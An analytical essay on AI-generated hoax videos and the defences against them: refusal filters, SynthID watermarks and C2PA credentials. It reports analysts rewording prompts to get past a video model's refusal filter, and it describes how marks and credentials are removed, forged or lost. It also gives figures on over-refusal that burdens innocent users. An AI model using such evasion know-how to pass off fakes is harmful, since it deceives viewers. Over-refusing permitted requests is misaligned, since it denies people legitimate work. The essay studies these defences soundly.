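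With only twenty claims, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, even assuming the claims were a random selection of false news. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts with a presenter reading out the falsehood, partly because the analysts asked for a news report as one way around a refusal. This sometimes worked, even though a filter aimed at deception ought to be stricter when a user asks for a news presenter.

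These videos appeared to break OpenAI's rules, but the filter usually let them through. A spokesperson told NewsGuard that the company prohibits misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and acts when it detects misuse. Since the filter allowed a video of an official tearing up ballots, it would not have blocked a harmless fake video of a rabbit.

Refusals worked better when the developer had a name or a face to look for. On 10 October the analysts asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief" and received someone resembling Volodymyr Zelensky, but the same prompt failed on 15 and 16 October. Similar attempts to get Donald Trump and Elon Musk failed. A developer can keep adding descriptions of a famous person to its filters, but it can't do that for a nonexistent cable car.

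### The price of catching more

Developers can catch more hoaxes by refusing more requests, but they will also turn away more people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI (2025) measured this trade-off for images in its system card for GPT-4o's image generator, comparing its filters alone with a system in which the chat model could also refuse. Letting the chat model refuse raised the share of acceptable requests that were wrongly refused from 5.9% to 14.4%, although on test prompts rather than in everyday use.

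Academic researchers have started to measure over-refusal in image models too. OVERT, a 2025 benchmark of 4,600 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, found widespread over-refusal among leading models. Such tests reveal filters that react to alarming words. A request for a hoax usually sounds innocent even though the result will mislead people, so a developer could do well on OVERT without knowing how to treat hoaxes like the rabbits.

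Even a good hoax filter would refuse many more innocent requests than hoaxes, because most people aren't making hoaxes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people were creating more than 3 billion images a week with its models in September 2026. Suppose each image is one request and 1 request in 1,000 is meant as a hoax. A filter that catches 90% of hoaxes and wrongly refuses 2% of other requests would then refuse about 2.7 million hoaxes and 60 million innocent requests a week.

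If 3 million of 3 billion weekly requests are for hoaxes, a filter that refuses 90% of them correctly blocks 2.7 million and misses 300,000. If it also refuses 2% of the other 2,997 million requests, it wrongly blocks about 60 million, so only about one refusal in 23 is correct.

In general, if p is the share of requests meant as hoaxes, r the share of hoaxes that the filter catches and w the share of other requests that it wrongly refuses, then the share of refusals that are correct is:

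pr / (pr + (1−p)w)

With r fixed at 90% and 3 billion requests a week, the results for a few other values are:

| Requests meant as hoaxes | Others wrongly refused | Correct refusals a week | Wrong refusals a week | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2.7 million | 60 million | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 27 million | 59 million | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.7 million | 3 million | 47% |
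| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 27 million | 3 million | 90% |

All of these inputs are guesses except the number of images. The 2% is within the Sora 2 table's range of wrong blocks (0.9% to 5.4%), but red-teamers wrote those prompts to be difficult, so ordinary requests should be blocked wrongly less often. The 90% is much too high, since it assumes that the filter can detect an intention that usually isn't visible. By November, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the total at 4 billion images a week, which raises the numbers of correct and wrong refusals by a third and leaves the percentages unchanged.

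A wrong refusal is usually a small annoyance, and the user can try again. But most correct refusals achieve very little too, because most hoaxes of this kind hurt nobody. If 1 hoax in 100 would have caused some real harm, the filter in the first row prevents 27,000 harmful hoaxes a week and wrongly refuses 60 million requests, or about 2,200 for each harmful hoax prevented. A developer might accept that ratio to stop people losing their savings, but it is too high when the typical harm is a wasted drive or an unnecessary bridge inspection.

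### Between refusing and complying

A developer has options between making exactly what the user asked for and making nothing. It could, for example, ask what the clip is for. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages questioning users to decide whether to refuse them, and their answers would be little help with that decision anyway. Scammers will say they are joking if the developer allows jokes but not scams, and if it refuses jokes too, pranksters will say they are making a film.

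Asking users what a clip is for is more useful when the answer changes how the developer marks it. Someone who says a shot is for a film could get it without a visible logo if they promise not to present it as real. If the shot later turns up as a hoax, the developer can cite the broken promise when it closes the account. Dishonest users would still lie, but they would risk losing their accounts.

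A developer can also restrict details that make an image or video look like a record of a real event. A model could refuse to add a real broadcaster's logo to a news studio, or the brand name and running clock of a home security camera to a picture of a garden. These details are visible, so the check on the finished image can detect them, which it can't do with a user's intention. If the cable car video used a real channel's branding, such a rule would have made it a little less convincing.

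A ban on using real brands is easy to justify. A broadcaster whose logo appears on invented news is an identifiable victim, and few film-makers need a real channel's logo. Banning every news desk or security-camera view would hinder many more film-makers, because so much fiction relies on them. It would also be easy to get around. Anyone with basic editing software can add a clock to the corner of a video, and the trampoline hoax needed only a caption that mentioned a security camera.

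These details are more useful as a reason to check a request more closely. Suppose that 1 in 20 requests for realistic news reports or security footage is meant as a hoax. The same filter, catching 90% of the hoaxes and wrongly refusing 2% of the other requests, would be right in about 70% of its refusals, up from 4%. Applying the filter only where hoaxes are common raises that share more than any likely improvement to the filter itself. The developer still has to decide whether those hoaxes do enough harm to justify refusing them, and a fake doorbell-camera video of rabbits does not.

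A model can also change the request. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0, in which the model reasons before it draws, to turn requests that break the rules into safe ones. On the same hostile prompts, 6.7% of images broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The filters caught a smaller share of those images (87.5%, compared with 96.1%), so just over 99% of prompts ended safely in both modes.

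Making a safe version works when there is something specific to leave out, such as blood. The rabbits are a hoax because they look real, so a safe version would have to look like a cartoon or include an obvious joke. Some users would be happy with that, but a film-maker wouldn't. A model that made a worse picture than requested without telling the user would be harder to deal with than one that refused. A developer that makes safe versions should tell the user what it changed and why.

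Requiring a visible mark on the clip avoids most of these difficulties, because the developer doesn't need to guess the user's purpose. Every Sora video carried one at launch. If the filter in the worked example added a logo instead of refusing, it would still make 60 million mistakes a week, but each would leave someone with a marked picture instead of nothing. A separate problem is that the mark may not survive until it reaches a viewer.

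Developers can also act later, once a hoax has a caption and people have reacted to it. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes both automated and human review. Google notifies users who break the rules, may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders and lets them appeal. Midjourney can warn users, give them a time-out or ban them. For Sora, OpenAI kept search tools that could trace a video back to the service, so it had some chance of finding the source of a hoax posted elsewhere.

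This suits hoaxes better than refusal does, because the developer can judge what someone did with the clip. It comes too late to help the person who drove to see the cable car. It would also have little effect on a man who posts one picture of an escaped wolf as a joke, because he doesn't plan to do it again. But it should discourage people who make money from accounts full of fake disasters, because they need to keep using the generator.

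### Where refused users go

Someone whose request fails can reword it, as NewsGuard's analysts did, or they can try another hosted service or download an open-weight model. Alibaba and Tencent have released open-weight video generators. Running one requires a powerful graphics card and some patience, or paying a website to run it. Many people will give up on a joke before doing that, though someone as persistent as the maker of the Bigfoot clips probably wouldn't.

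Suppose that a developer marks everything it makes, and that the mark removes a fraction m of the harm a hoax would otherwise do. Suppose too that if the developer refuses, a share s of the hoaxers get the same clip from a model that adds no mark. If 100 people ask for hoaxes, making and marking the clips leaves 100(1−m) units of harm, while refusing leaves 100s. Refusal does better only if:

s < 1 − m

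If marks remove half the harm, refusal is better as long as fewer than half of the hoaxers switch to another tool. If marks remove only a tenth, because hardly anyone notices them, refusal is better unless more than 90% switch. So if marks barely work, there is a fairly strong argument for refusing, at least when the harm is serious enough to justify some wrong refusals. How much harm marks remove and how many hoaxers switch are both still guesses, and both will differ between users. A teenager with a funny idea will often drop it, whereas someone who earns a living from viral fakes will find another tool.

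The calculation counts only the hoaxers. In the worked example, the filter refuses about 22 innocent people for every hoaxer, and some of those people will also leave for a model with fewer restrictions. Their film shots and birthday jokes will then reach the internet without a mark. A strict filter can therefore increase the amount of unmarked synthetic footage even if it stops some hoaxes, and anyone checking a suspicious clip can conclude less from a missing mark.

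## Visible and invisible watermarks

A developer that lets its model make a hoax can add a visible or an invisible watermark. A visible watermark is a logo or text, such as the small cloud that moved around the frame of every Sora video. An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels, and it tells viewers nothing until someone runs the file through a detector.

### Who can read each mark

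A visible mark works on any screen, but viewers still have to understand it. NewsGuard's analysts made 20 Sora videos of false news stories and asked three chatbots whether each video was real and whether AI had made it. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok failed 30% of these tests even with the Sora logo in place. It described one clip as a segment from "Sora News", an outlet that doesn't exist. A person who has never heard of Sora could make the same mistake, so the words "made with AI" would be a better mark than a brand name.

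ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the tests with the logo, and Google's Gemini failed none. On copies without the logo, the failure rates rose to 95% for Grok, 92.5% for ChatGPT and 78% for Gemini. The chatbots had evidently relied mainly on the logo.

Reading an invisible watermark requires access to a detector. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US government's standards agency, distinguishes public schemes, where anyone can get everything needed to find the mark, from private ones. Google's SynthID watermark, in use since 2023, falls somewhere between the two. Google gave journalists and researchers a detector in May 2025. It opened the detector's website to everyone on 7 October 2026, according to Constantin's *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (2026). Google still runs the software on its own computers, which makes it harder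 for attackers to study.

Users have to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. Google confirmed, when Simons asked, that there is no other way to sign in (*Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, 2026).

### How an invisible watermark works

Google DeepMind developed the SynthID watermark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images and video frames. Google adds this version to finished pictures, so it can be used on the output of any generator.

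After the generator makes a picture, a neural network called the encoder adds a watermark by producing a copy with slightly different pixels. The changes depend on the picture, which makes it harder to transfer the pattern from one image to another. People then post the copy, and they or their apps compress, crop or filter it along the way. To check the posted image, a second network, the decoder, scores how strongly the watermark seems to be present. It doesn't need the original picture or the prompt. If the score is above a threshold, the detector reports a watermark.

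To train the networks, the researchers simulate this journey. The encoder marks a picture, software alters it at random, and the decoder has to tell it from an unmarked picture altered in the same way. In symbols, training looks for the encoder f and decoder g that minimise:

E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, τ is a random alteration, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and E is the average over many pictures and alterations. The condition on the right limits d, the difference a person would notice between the original and the marked copy, to a small amount ε. A larger ε would allow a stronger pattern that survives more damage, but people would start to see the pattern.

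The pattern can also carry a message, such as a number identifying the model or company that made the picture. SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partners, stores 136 bits (ones and zeros) in an image. Longer messages are harder to recover, so SynthID detects the watermark separately from reading the message. It may therefore still detect the watermark in a damaged image when part of the message is unreadable.

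### Whether it shows and whether it lasts

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O against seven other watermarks. To see whether people noticed the watermarks, they collected 10,000 ratings for each system on 1,000 AI-generated images, half with the watermark and half without. Raters saw one version at a time and looked for visible flaws. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws, while StegaStamp, one of the most durable competitors against several kinds of damage, added the most.

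During development, team members took a harder test: they saw the original and the marked copy side by side and tried to pick out the copy. The team aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some images are harder to mark invisibly, including black-and-white photographs, pixel art and logos with a few flat colours. The developer can leave nearly uniform images unmarked, which does little harm here because such images rarely make convincing hoaxes.

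To test durability, the researchers used 10,000 photographs and 30 ordinary alterations, including compression, cropping, rotation, filters and added text. They set the detection threshold so that about 1 in 1,000 unmarked images would be falsely flagged. The detector found 99.98% of the watermarks when the alterations varied randomly in strength and 99.72% when every alteration was at its strongest. The best competitor found 90.62% and 83.37%.

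Viral clips are usually altered in more than one way, so the results for combined alterations are more relevant to hoaxes. At full strength, SynthID-O still detected 98.06% of the watermarks after combined alterations, while the best competitor detected 55.96%. But these were photographs that went through the alterations once. A clip that people download and repost for a year may pass through many apps, each of which compresses it again.

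Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that researchers should measure a watermark's durability over the whole route a file takes. They define durability as the chance that a detector can still find a mark at the end of the route, if it could find the mark at the start. If each repost independently preserved a watermark 90% of the time, 59% of copies would still have a readable one after five reposts. Real reposts aren't independent, since a mark that survives one round of compression will probably survive a similar round. Still, a high survival rate for a single step doesn't guarantee a high rate for the whole route.

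The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, warns fact-checkers that Google's SynthID detector may struggle with very compressed or heavily edited files. It also mentions a July test in which Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after a simple edit. Meta uses a different watermark, Content Seal, so SynthID's results are little evidence of how well Content Seal works.

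### Setting the threshold

A detector has to tolerate some damage to the picture, and the more it tolerates, the more often it will find a watermark that isn't there. In a simplified case, suppose the encoder hides the same sequence of 100 bits in every picture. An undamaged copy matches all 100, while an unmarked picture matches about 50 by luck, because each bit the detector reads from it has an even chance of being right.

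If the detector requires at least 75 matches, an unmarked image will pass as marked about 3 times in 10 million, which would cause about 850 false alarms in 3 billion unmarked images. The table compares this threshold with a looser and a stricter one. The last column assumes that editing has damaged a marked image enough that the detector reads each bit correctly 80% of the time.

| Matches required | Chance that an unmarked image passes | False alarms in 3 billion unmarked images | Damaged marked images found |
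|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 4 in 100,000 | about 118,000 | 99% |
| 75 of 100 | 3 in 10 million | about 850 | 91% |
| 80 of 100 | 6 in 10 billion | about 2 | 56% |

A developer could reasonably choose any of these rows, depending on which mistake it considers worse. Harmless hoaxes favour a strict threshold, because a missed watermark usually means that someone keeps believing the hoax, while a false alarm could discredit a witness's genuine video.

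The arithmetic assumes that the bits are independent, but Gowal and colleagues warn that in practice the bits usually don't behave like fair coin tosses. If the 100 bits came in 50 identical pairs, for example, the 75-match rule would cause about 460,000 false alarms in 3 billion images instead of 850.

They recommend measuring errors on real pictures instead. The developer collects n pictures that it knows are unmarked and runs the decoder on all of them. For a new picture, it counts how many of the n score at least as high, and calculates:

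(1 + count) / (n + 1)

A small result means an unmarked picture would rarely score so high. If the developer has 999 unmarked test pictures and none scores as high as the new one, the result is 1 in 1,000. Reaching 3 in 10 million would take more than three million test pictures, so very low error rates are hard to prove. The detector can also return no verdict when a score is doubtful.

The more files people check, the stricter the threshold must be. Constantin reports that Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day. If all of those files were unmarked, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, whereas a rate of 3 in 10 million would produce one every three or four days. A platform that scanned every upload would need an even lower rate.

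As with refusals, a positive result is more reliable when watermarks are common among the images checked. At a rate of 1 false alarm per 1,000 unmarked images, about half of a detector's positive results will be wrong if 1 in 1,000 of the images checked has a watermark, but only about 1% will be wrong if 1 in 10 has one. A fact-checker who looks only at suspicious clips is closer to the second case, and so can rely on a positive result more than a platform that scans everything can.

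### Who marks their output

Google has put SynthID on more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, Constantin reports. OpenAI adopted it for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, alongside signed records called Content Credentials, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Google's public detector also reads marks from the chip maker Nvidia and the Korean internet company Kakao, and is due to support Apple's soon. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists the voice company ElevenLabs as another partner.

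This sharing makes checking easier. Simons points out that Gemini finds only Google's marks and OpenAI's page finds only OpenAI's, so someone with a clip of unknown origin had to try both. They still need separate tools for Meta's watermark and for the one that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, adds to its AI tools' output.

Coverage among smaller companies was poor in March 2025. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 image generators that month and found some machine-readable mark in the output of 19, but an invisible watermark in only eight. Nearly all the companies that ran a service on their own model used some kind of machine-readable mark, and most of those without one relied on other companies' models. The researchers couldn't find a watermark in images from many of the services that used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which both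 release open-weight models. OpenAI has since adopted SynthID, so the share of all AI images with a watermark is probably much higher now.

Visible marks are becoming rarer. Nine of the 50 systems in the same count used them. Android Authority notes that ChatGPT no longer adds one, and neither do Midjourney or Google's AI Studio, a service for developers. OpenAI tells users who want a visible mark to ask for it in the prompt.

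When Google launched the image model Nano Banana Pro, it removed the visible Gemini logo from images for subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, but kept it for lower tiers, according to Briefly's *Google's new Nano Banana Pro uses Gemini 3 power*. The idea was that professionals needed images without a logo. But price is a bad way to separate film-makers from hoaxers, because someone who earns money from viral fakes can also afford a subscription, and the maker of the Bigfoot clips already had an expensive one.

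In August 2026 Google dropped this distinction and let users of Gemini and its film-making tool, Flow, switch off the visible mark. Google's Josh Woodward said the setting covers images, videos and songs, except in countries where the law requires a visible mark (quoted in Thurrott, 2026). The invisible watermark stays on regardless of the setting.

### What marks cost creators

A visible logo can make a finished work unusable. In *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the company's video model complains that the logo rules out everything "from an instagram post to a feature film". The user doesn't mind the invisible watermark and asks why it isn't enough.

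Another post, *Regression*, describes a problem with using Flow to turn still images from Gemini into video. Flow treated the star-shaped logo in the corner as an object in the scene, so the logo moved or warped from frame to frame. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images* gives the everyday example of a slide presentation in which the logo looks out of place.

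These complaints come from a few users, but the damage they describe is plausible. A small notice in a film's credits would inform the audience as well as a logo would, but it would be lost if somebody cut out a scene and posted it.

An invisible watermark hardly burdens creators compared with a visible one. Raters could barely detect its effect on the picture, and Gowal and colleagues aim for it to add less than 10% to generation time.

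Invisible watermarks raise a privacy concern because creators can't see what the hidden message contains, and a 136-bit message has more than enough room to give every user a unique number. OpenAI says its checking tool doesn't identify who made a file. A developer that wants creators to accept invisible watermarks should publish what it stores in them and whether it can trace a file to an account.

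Watermarks can also cause problems for people who use AI to retouch real photographs. Google's detector reports that a file "was made or edited with Google AI", but doesn't distinguish between the two. If someone films a real rabbit on a trampoline and brightens the picture with an AI tool, the result may carry a watermark that sceptics will treat as proof of a fake. Simons reports that, according to Google, the detector can highlight which parts of a picture contain the watermark. That should help when the edit affects only part of the frame, but probably not when it changes the whole frame.

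### When there is no mark

People can lose a watermark by accident or remove it on purpose. NIST found in 2024 that researchers had repeatedly removed most kinds of watermark then in use, and visible logos are generally the easiest to remove. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reports that a Sora clip without its logo drew almost 5 million likes on TikTok in October 2025. The clip, which is about as harmless as the rabbits, shows a woman on a subway train proposing to a stranger, who accepts. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that easy removal was no reason to stop using watermarks.

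An invisible watermark is useful when the visible one is gone. Chomnalez and Marchl removed the logo from five Nano Banana Pro images and gave them to Gemini, which recognised all five as AI-generated. The sample is small, but the contrast with Gemini's 78% failure rate on unmarked Sora videos is large.

OpenAI warns that a negative result doesn't show that a file is genuine. The file may be older than the watermark, come from a product that doesn't add one, or have lost it through editing. The value of a negative result depends on what share of fakes still have a readable mark. If f is again the share of clips that are fake and k the share of those fakes with a readable mark, then, ignoring false alarms, the chance that a clip without a mark is fake is:

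f(1−k) / (1−fk)

Suppose 30% of clips are fake. If a tenth of the fakes have readable watermarks, an unmarked clip still has a 28% chance of being fake, so checking for a mark barely helps the viewer. The chance falls to 18% if half the fakes are marked, and to 4% if nine-tenths are. Each additional developer that adds watermarks therefore makes real footage a little easier to trust, but it also makes the remaining unmarked fakes more convincing, at least to people who have learned to expect a mark.

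An attacker could also forge a watermark on a genuine recording. A politician caught on video, for example, could use one to claim that the footage was AI-generated. Gowal and colleagues treat forgery as a serious threat. One of their defences is to keep a compact record of each image the generator makes, so that a suspicious file must match a stored record as well as contain the right mark to count as generated.

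### What a watermark does for a harmless hoax

A watermark would have been some help with the picture of the damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. If Network Rail's staff had checked the picture and found a mark, they would have had good reason to suspect a hoax within minutes. But they couldn't safely have cancelled the inspection on that basis alone, because a passer-by might have used AI to sharpen a photograph of real damage. If they had found no mark, they would have been no better off.

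Fact-checkers can make better use of invisible watermarks, since they have time and are trying to establish where a clip came from. For the bear cub on the highway, Lead Stories could point to an invisible watermark. This is stronger evidence than the detection tools' estimates for the cargo ship, and readers can repeat the check. OpenAI's tool accepts still images and audio but not video, so journalists have been trying it on screenshots from clips, according to EBU.

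Viewers rarely check for invisible watermarks. To check the trampoline rabbits, they would have had to suspect the clip, save it, sign in to a detector and upload the file, which is a lot of effort for a harmless video. Google's roughly one million checks a day cover every kind of picture, and that one video had many times as many views in its first day. Even with a perfect invisible watermark, most of those people would have watched it and sent it to their families before anyone published the result of a check.

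## C2PA credentials: what they record and where they are lost

An invisible watermark can hold only a short message. A developer can include more information, such as which model made a clip and when, by attaching a signed record to the file. The usual format for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. By July 2026, C2PA had more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates.

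Engineers call the record a manifest, and its public name is a Content Credential. If the trampoline rabbits video had reached viewers with an intact credential from the model's developer, anyone with a checking tool could have confirmed within seconds that it was AI-generated, but keeping the credential intact is difficult.

### How the record works

The basic unit of a credential is an assertion, a statement about the file. In the specification C2PA (2026) published in January, assertions cover things like how the file was created, what editors changed and which device took a photograph. Version 2.4, published in April, keeps the same structure.

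The program that creates the credential, such as a video generator or a camera's software, gathers the assertions into a claim. The claim lists each assertion with its hash, a short code calculated from the assertion's data. Changing a single character of an assertion changes its hash, so a checking tool would find a mismatch.

Another hash, called the hard binding, ties the record to the file. The program calculates it from the file's bytes, and the checking tool later repeats the calculation. If someone has moved the credential to a different clip, the two hashes won't match. The calculation has to skip some bytes, including the credential itself, because a record can't contain its own hash.

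The program then signs the claim with a private key, a long secret number. A certificate links the matching public key to a named signer, such as OpenAI, and an outside authority vouches for the certificate. The checking tool uses the public key to test the signature and checks that the authority is on a trusted list. C2PA maintains the main list, and users can add others. Web browsers use a similar system to confirm they have reached a bank's real website. C2PA also keeps a separate list of trusted time-stamping services, whose signed dates let a tool check that the certificate was valid when the claim was signed (C2PA, 2025).

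A credential can pass at three levels. It is "well-formed" if it follows the format, and "valid" if the signature also works and nobody has altered the record since. It is "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the list. This last check matters because anyone can create a certificate in the name of a television channel and use it to sign a claim.

### The entry for an AI-made clip

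A generator declares that it made a clip in an assertion about actions. With the minimum content that C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) requires, the entry for an imaginary clip would look like this:

```
"action": "c2pa.created",
"when": "2026-12-01T21:14:00Z",
"softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Video Generator" },
"digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia"
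```

The first three lines give the action, the time and the software, and the last line classifies the source. Its value means that a trained model made the whole clip. The value comes from a vocabulary kept by the news industry body IPTC, and in real files it appears as a full web address. Other values cover photographs enhanced with AI and edits made by hand.

A C2PA credential can be far more precise than a watermark. If someone brightened a real video with an AI tool, the credential could list the original recording and the AI edit separately, along with which seconds and which part of the frame the edit changed. Recording those details is optional, and some editing tools can't do it.

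A developer can also include the prompt in the credentials. This would be useful evidence about a hoax, since a request for "blurry doorbell footage of rabbits" suggests what the user wanted viewers to believe. But prompts can contain personal information, and C2PA advises developers to get the user's consent first, which a hoaxer has little reason to give.

### A fox on a bus

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for a video of a fox sitting on a night bus, as if another passenger had filmed it on a phone. The developer attaches a credential and adds an invisible watermark. At this point, a checking tool would find a trusted credential with the developer's signature and the entry shown above. The tool's user would learn that the video was AI-generated, but probably not who asked for it.

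The maker then trims and darkens the clip. An editing program that supports C2PA checks the existing credential and copies it into a new one as part of the clip's history. It adds entries for opening and editing the file, calculates a new hash and signs the result. The tool would now report a trusted credential from the editing company, with the AI generation still in the history. It could no longer check the original hash, because the file doesn't contain the untrimmed clip, and would have to rely on the editing program's check.

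An editing program that doesn't support C2PA would break the chain of provenance records. If it kept the old record, the hash would no longer match the file, and a verification tool would report an invalid credential. This would look like tampering even if the maker had only trimmed the clip. If the program dropped the record, the tool would find no credential.

Next, the maker posts the properly edited version on a platform that deletes metadata, the extra information stored with a file. Some social media sites do this, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). Anyone who downloaded the clip and checked it would find no credential. Even a platform that kept the credential would usually break the hash by compressing the video. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that re-encoding breaks the hash even if the picture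 looks unchanged. The platform would have to sign a new credential for its compressed copy.

A viewer then makes a screen recording of the fox. The recording is a new file, so it would lack the credential even if the original file still had it. *Origin Lens* (2026), a design for a phone app that checks images, falls back on other signals in this situation, including watermarks. A detector might still find the fox's watermark, because it is part of the picture that the recording copies.

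The viewer reposts the recording with the caption "Look who was on my bus last night". A credential checker would find nothing, just as it would for a genuine video of a fox shot on an ordinary phone. If the viewer instead ran the recording through an editing program that supports C2PA, the file would have a trusted credential again, but its history would begin with a file of unknown origin. Someone who noticed only that the clip had a credential might trust it more than they should.

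### Following a watermark back to the record

A watermark can help people recover a lost credential. When the developer generates the clip, it stores a copy of the credential in an online database and puts an identifier for that copy in the watermark. If someone later checks the screen recording of the fox, the tool reads the identifier and retrieves the stored credential. C2PA calls this link a soft binding because it identifies the content of the picture and doesn't depend on the exact bytes of the file.

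The unique part of a C2PA identifier is 128 bits long, so it would just fit into the 136-bit message of a SynthID-O watermark. A developer can instead use a fingerprint, a code calculated from the picture's visible features. The tool then searches the database for a close match.

Recovery fails if the watermark is too damaged to read or the developer never stored the record. It is also less secure than a hard binding. *Authenticated Contradictions* describes attacks in which someone alters a picture until it matches another picture's record, so that it appears to have a legitimate history. Few people would do this for a harmless hoax such as a fox on a bus, but a tool that recovers a record should still show the stored preview image, if there is one, so that the user can compare it with the clip.

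### What a valid credential shows

A valid credential shows that the holder of a particular key signed statements about the file, and that nobody has changed those statements or the protected parts of the file since. It doesn't show that the statements are true. If a signer on the trusted list labels an AI-generated video as a camera recording, the signature will still be valid.

A C2PA credential also doesn't show that an event happened as a viewer imagines it. The BBC could have filmed its spaghetti harvest with a modern signing camera and obtained a valid credential, because the spaghetti really was hanging from the trees, while the hoax was in the narration.

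A missing credential shows even less, because most genuine footage has never had one and a fake can easily lose its own. In its plain-language explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that it doesn't want to create a two-tier system in which such media automatically count as less trustworthy.

The system also has security problems. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) concluded that C2PA doesn't yet achieve even its limited goals of detecting changes to the credential and to the protected parts of the file. It found that attackers could replace a time stamp without detection and that approved checking tools sometimes disagreed about the same image.

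A photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that he could make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues checked the image months later, Adobe's tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy, since asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a downloadable list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids using one.

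Credentials can also fail as they age. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed its check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The specification's time stamps should prevent this, so the fault may lie in how people apply the standard. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

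For harmless hoaxes, these attacks matter less than the ordinary loss of credentials. Someone who wants to pass off a generated fox as real doesn't need to forge a credential, because a screen recording removes the original one. Forgery is a bigger danger when the fake shows a crime or a battle, since a false camera credential could persuade a journalist that it is real.

### OpenAI's two layers

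OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to images since 2024, starting with DALL-E 3. On 19 May 2026 it began adding the SynthID watermark to images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex or its developer interface. OpenAI intends the watermark as a backup for when the credential is lost.

OpenAI extended the watermark to audio on 31 July but doesn't attach credentials to audio files, according to its help page. A fake recording of a talking parrot made with OpenAI's tools therefore has no credentials to identify it as AI-generated if the watermark is lost.

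Anyone can upload an image, audio file or PDF to OpenAI's verification tool, which reports on the credential and the watermark separately. A sample result in *Content provenance*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, shows a trusted credential but no watermark. The tool counts a credential as detected only if OpenAI issued it and it records AI generation. It could therefore report "not detected" for an image signed by another company's editing program, even if the new credential includes OpenAI's record in its history.

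If the tool finds neither signal, it doesn't rule out that OpenAI's models were involved in making the file. Someone who only wants to know whether the fox is real will be disappointed, but a "not AI" result would be wrong for every AI-made hoax that had lost its marks.

Two users have reported credentials missing from OpenAI's own products. In *C2PA not working on ChatGPT Images*, Hamza_Javed found none on newly generated pictures. Someone replying on OpenAI's forum agreed that this was unexpected and suggested a gradual rollout, the download method or stripped metadata as possible causes. In *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, another user uploaded an OpenAI image to ChatGPT and found that the copy in the chat seemed to have lost its credential, although OpenAI's tool still found both signals in the original. These are isolated reports, but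 they suggest that credentials can be lost before a file reaches social media.

### The missing Sora credentials

OpenAI promised in its September 2025 launch statement for Sora 2 that "All Sora videos also embed C2PA metadata". In the system card, it also listed credentials "on all assets" from its own products.

*OpenAI Does Not Appear to be Applying Watermarks Honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this after a user checked downloaded videos with two C2PA tools. The tools found no credential in videos with the visible Sora logo. They found one only in a video downloaded without the logo, an option for subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan.

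Another reader, who didn't claim to speak for OpenAI, replied that C2PA isn't a watermark and that OpenAI's phrase "invisible provenance signals" probably meant something like SynthID. The user agreed that C2PA isn't a watermark but noted that OpenAI had still promised credentials on every video. The user seems right, since the launch statement names C2PA.

The test covered one person's downloads through the website, and OpenAI has since closed Sora, so nobody can easily repeat it. The user didn't consider the gap very dangerous because people can delete credentials anyway, but many people would never have bothered. Within weeks of the launch, free tools could remove the logo, which left a clip with neither mark if the credential was already missing. OpenAI could still try to trace such a clip with its internal search tools, but an outside fact-checker couldn't.

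### Signing real photographs instead

Camera makers can also sign real pictures as people take them. In principle, a fake picture of a fox would then stand out because it would lack a camera's signature.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* adds a C2PA signature when a photo is taken. It also checks that the subject is three-dimensional, to catch people who photograph a picture on a screen. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that Sony has opened the service to individual photographers, who need a licence and a compatible camera. As of December 2026, the service supports only still images, so it couldn't authenticate a video of real rabbits on a trampoline.

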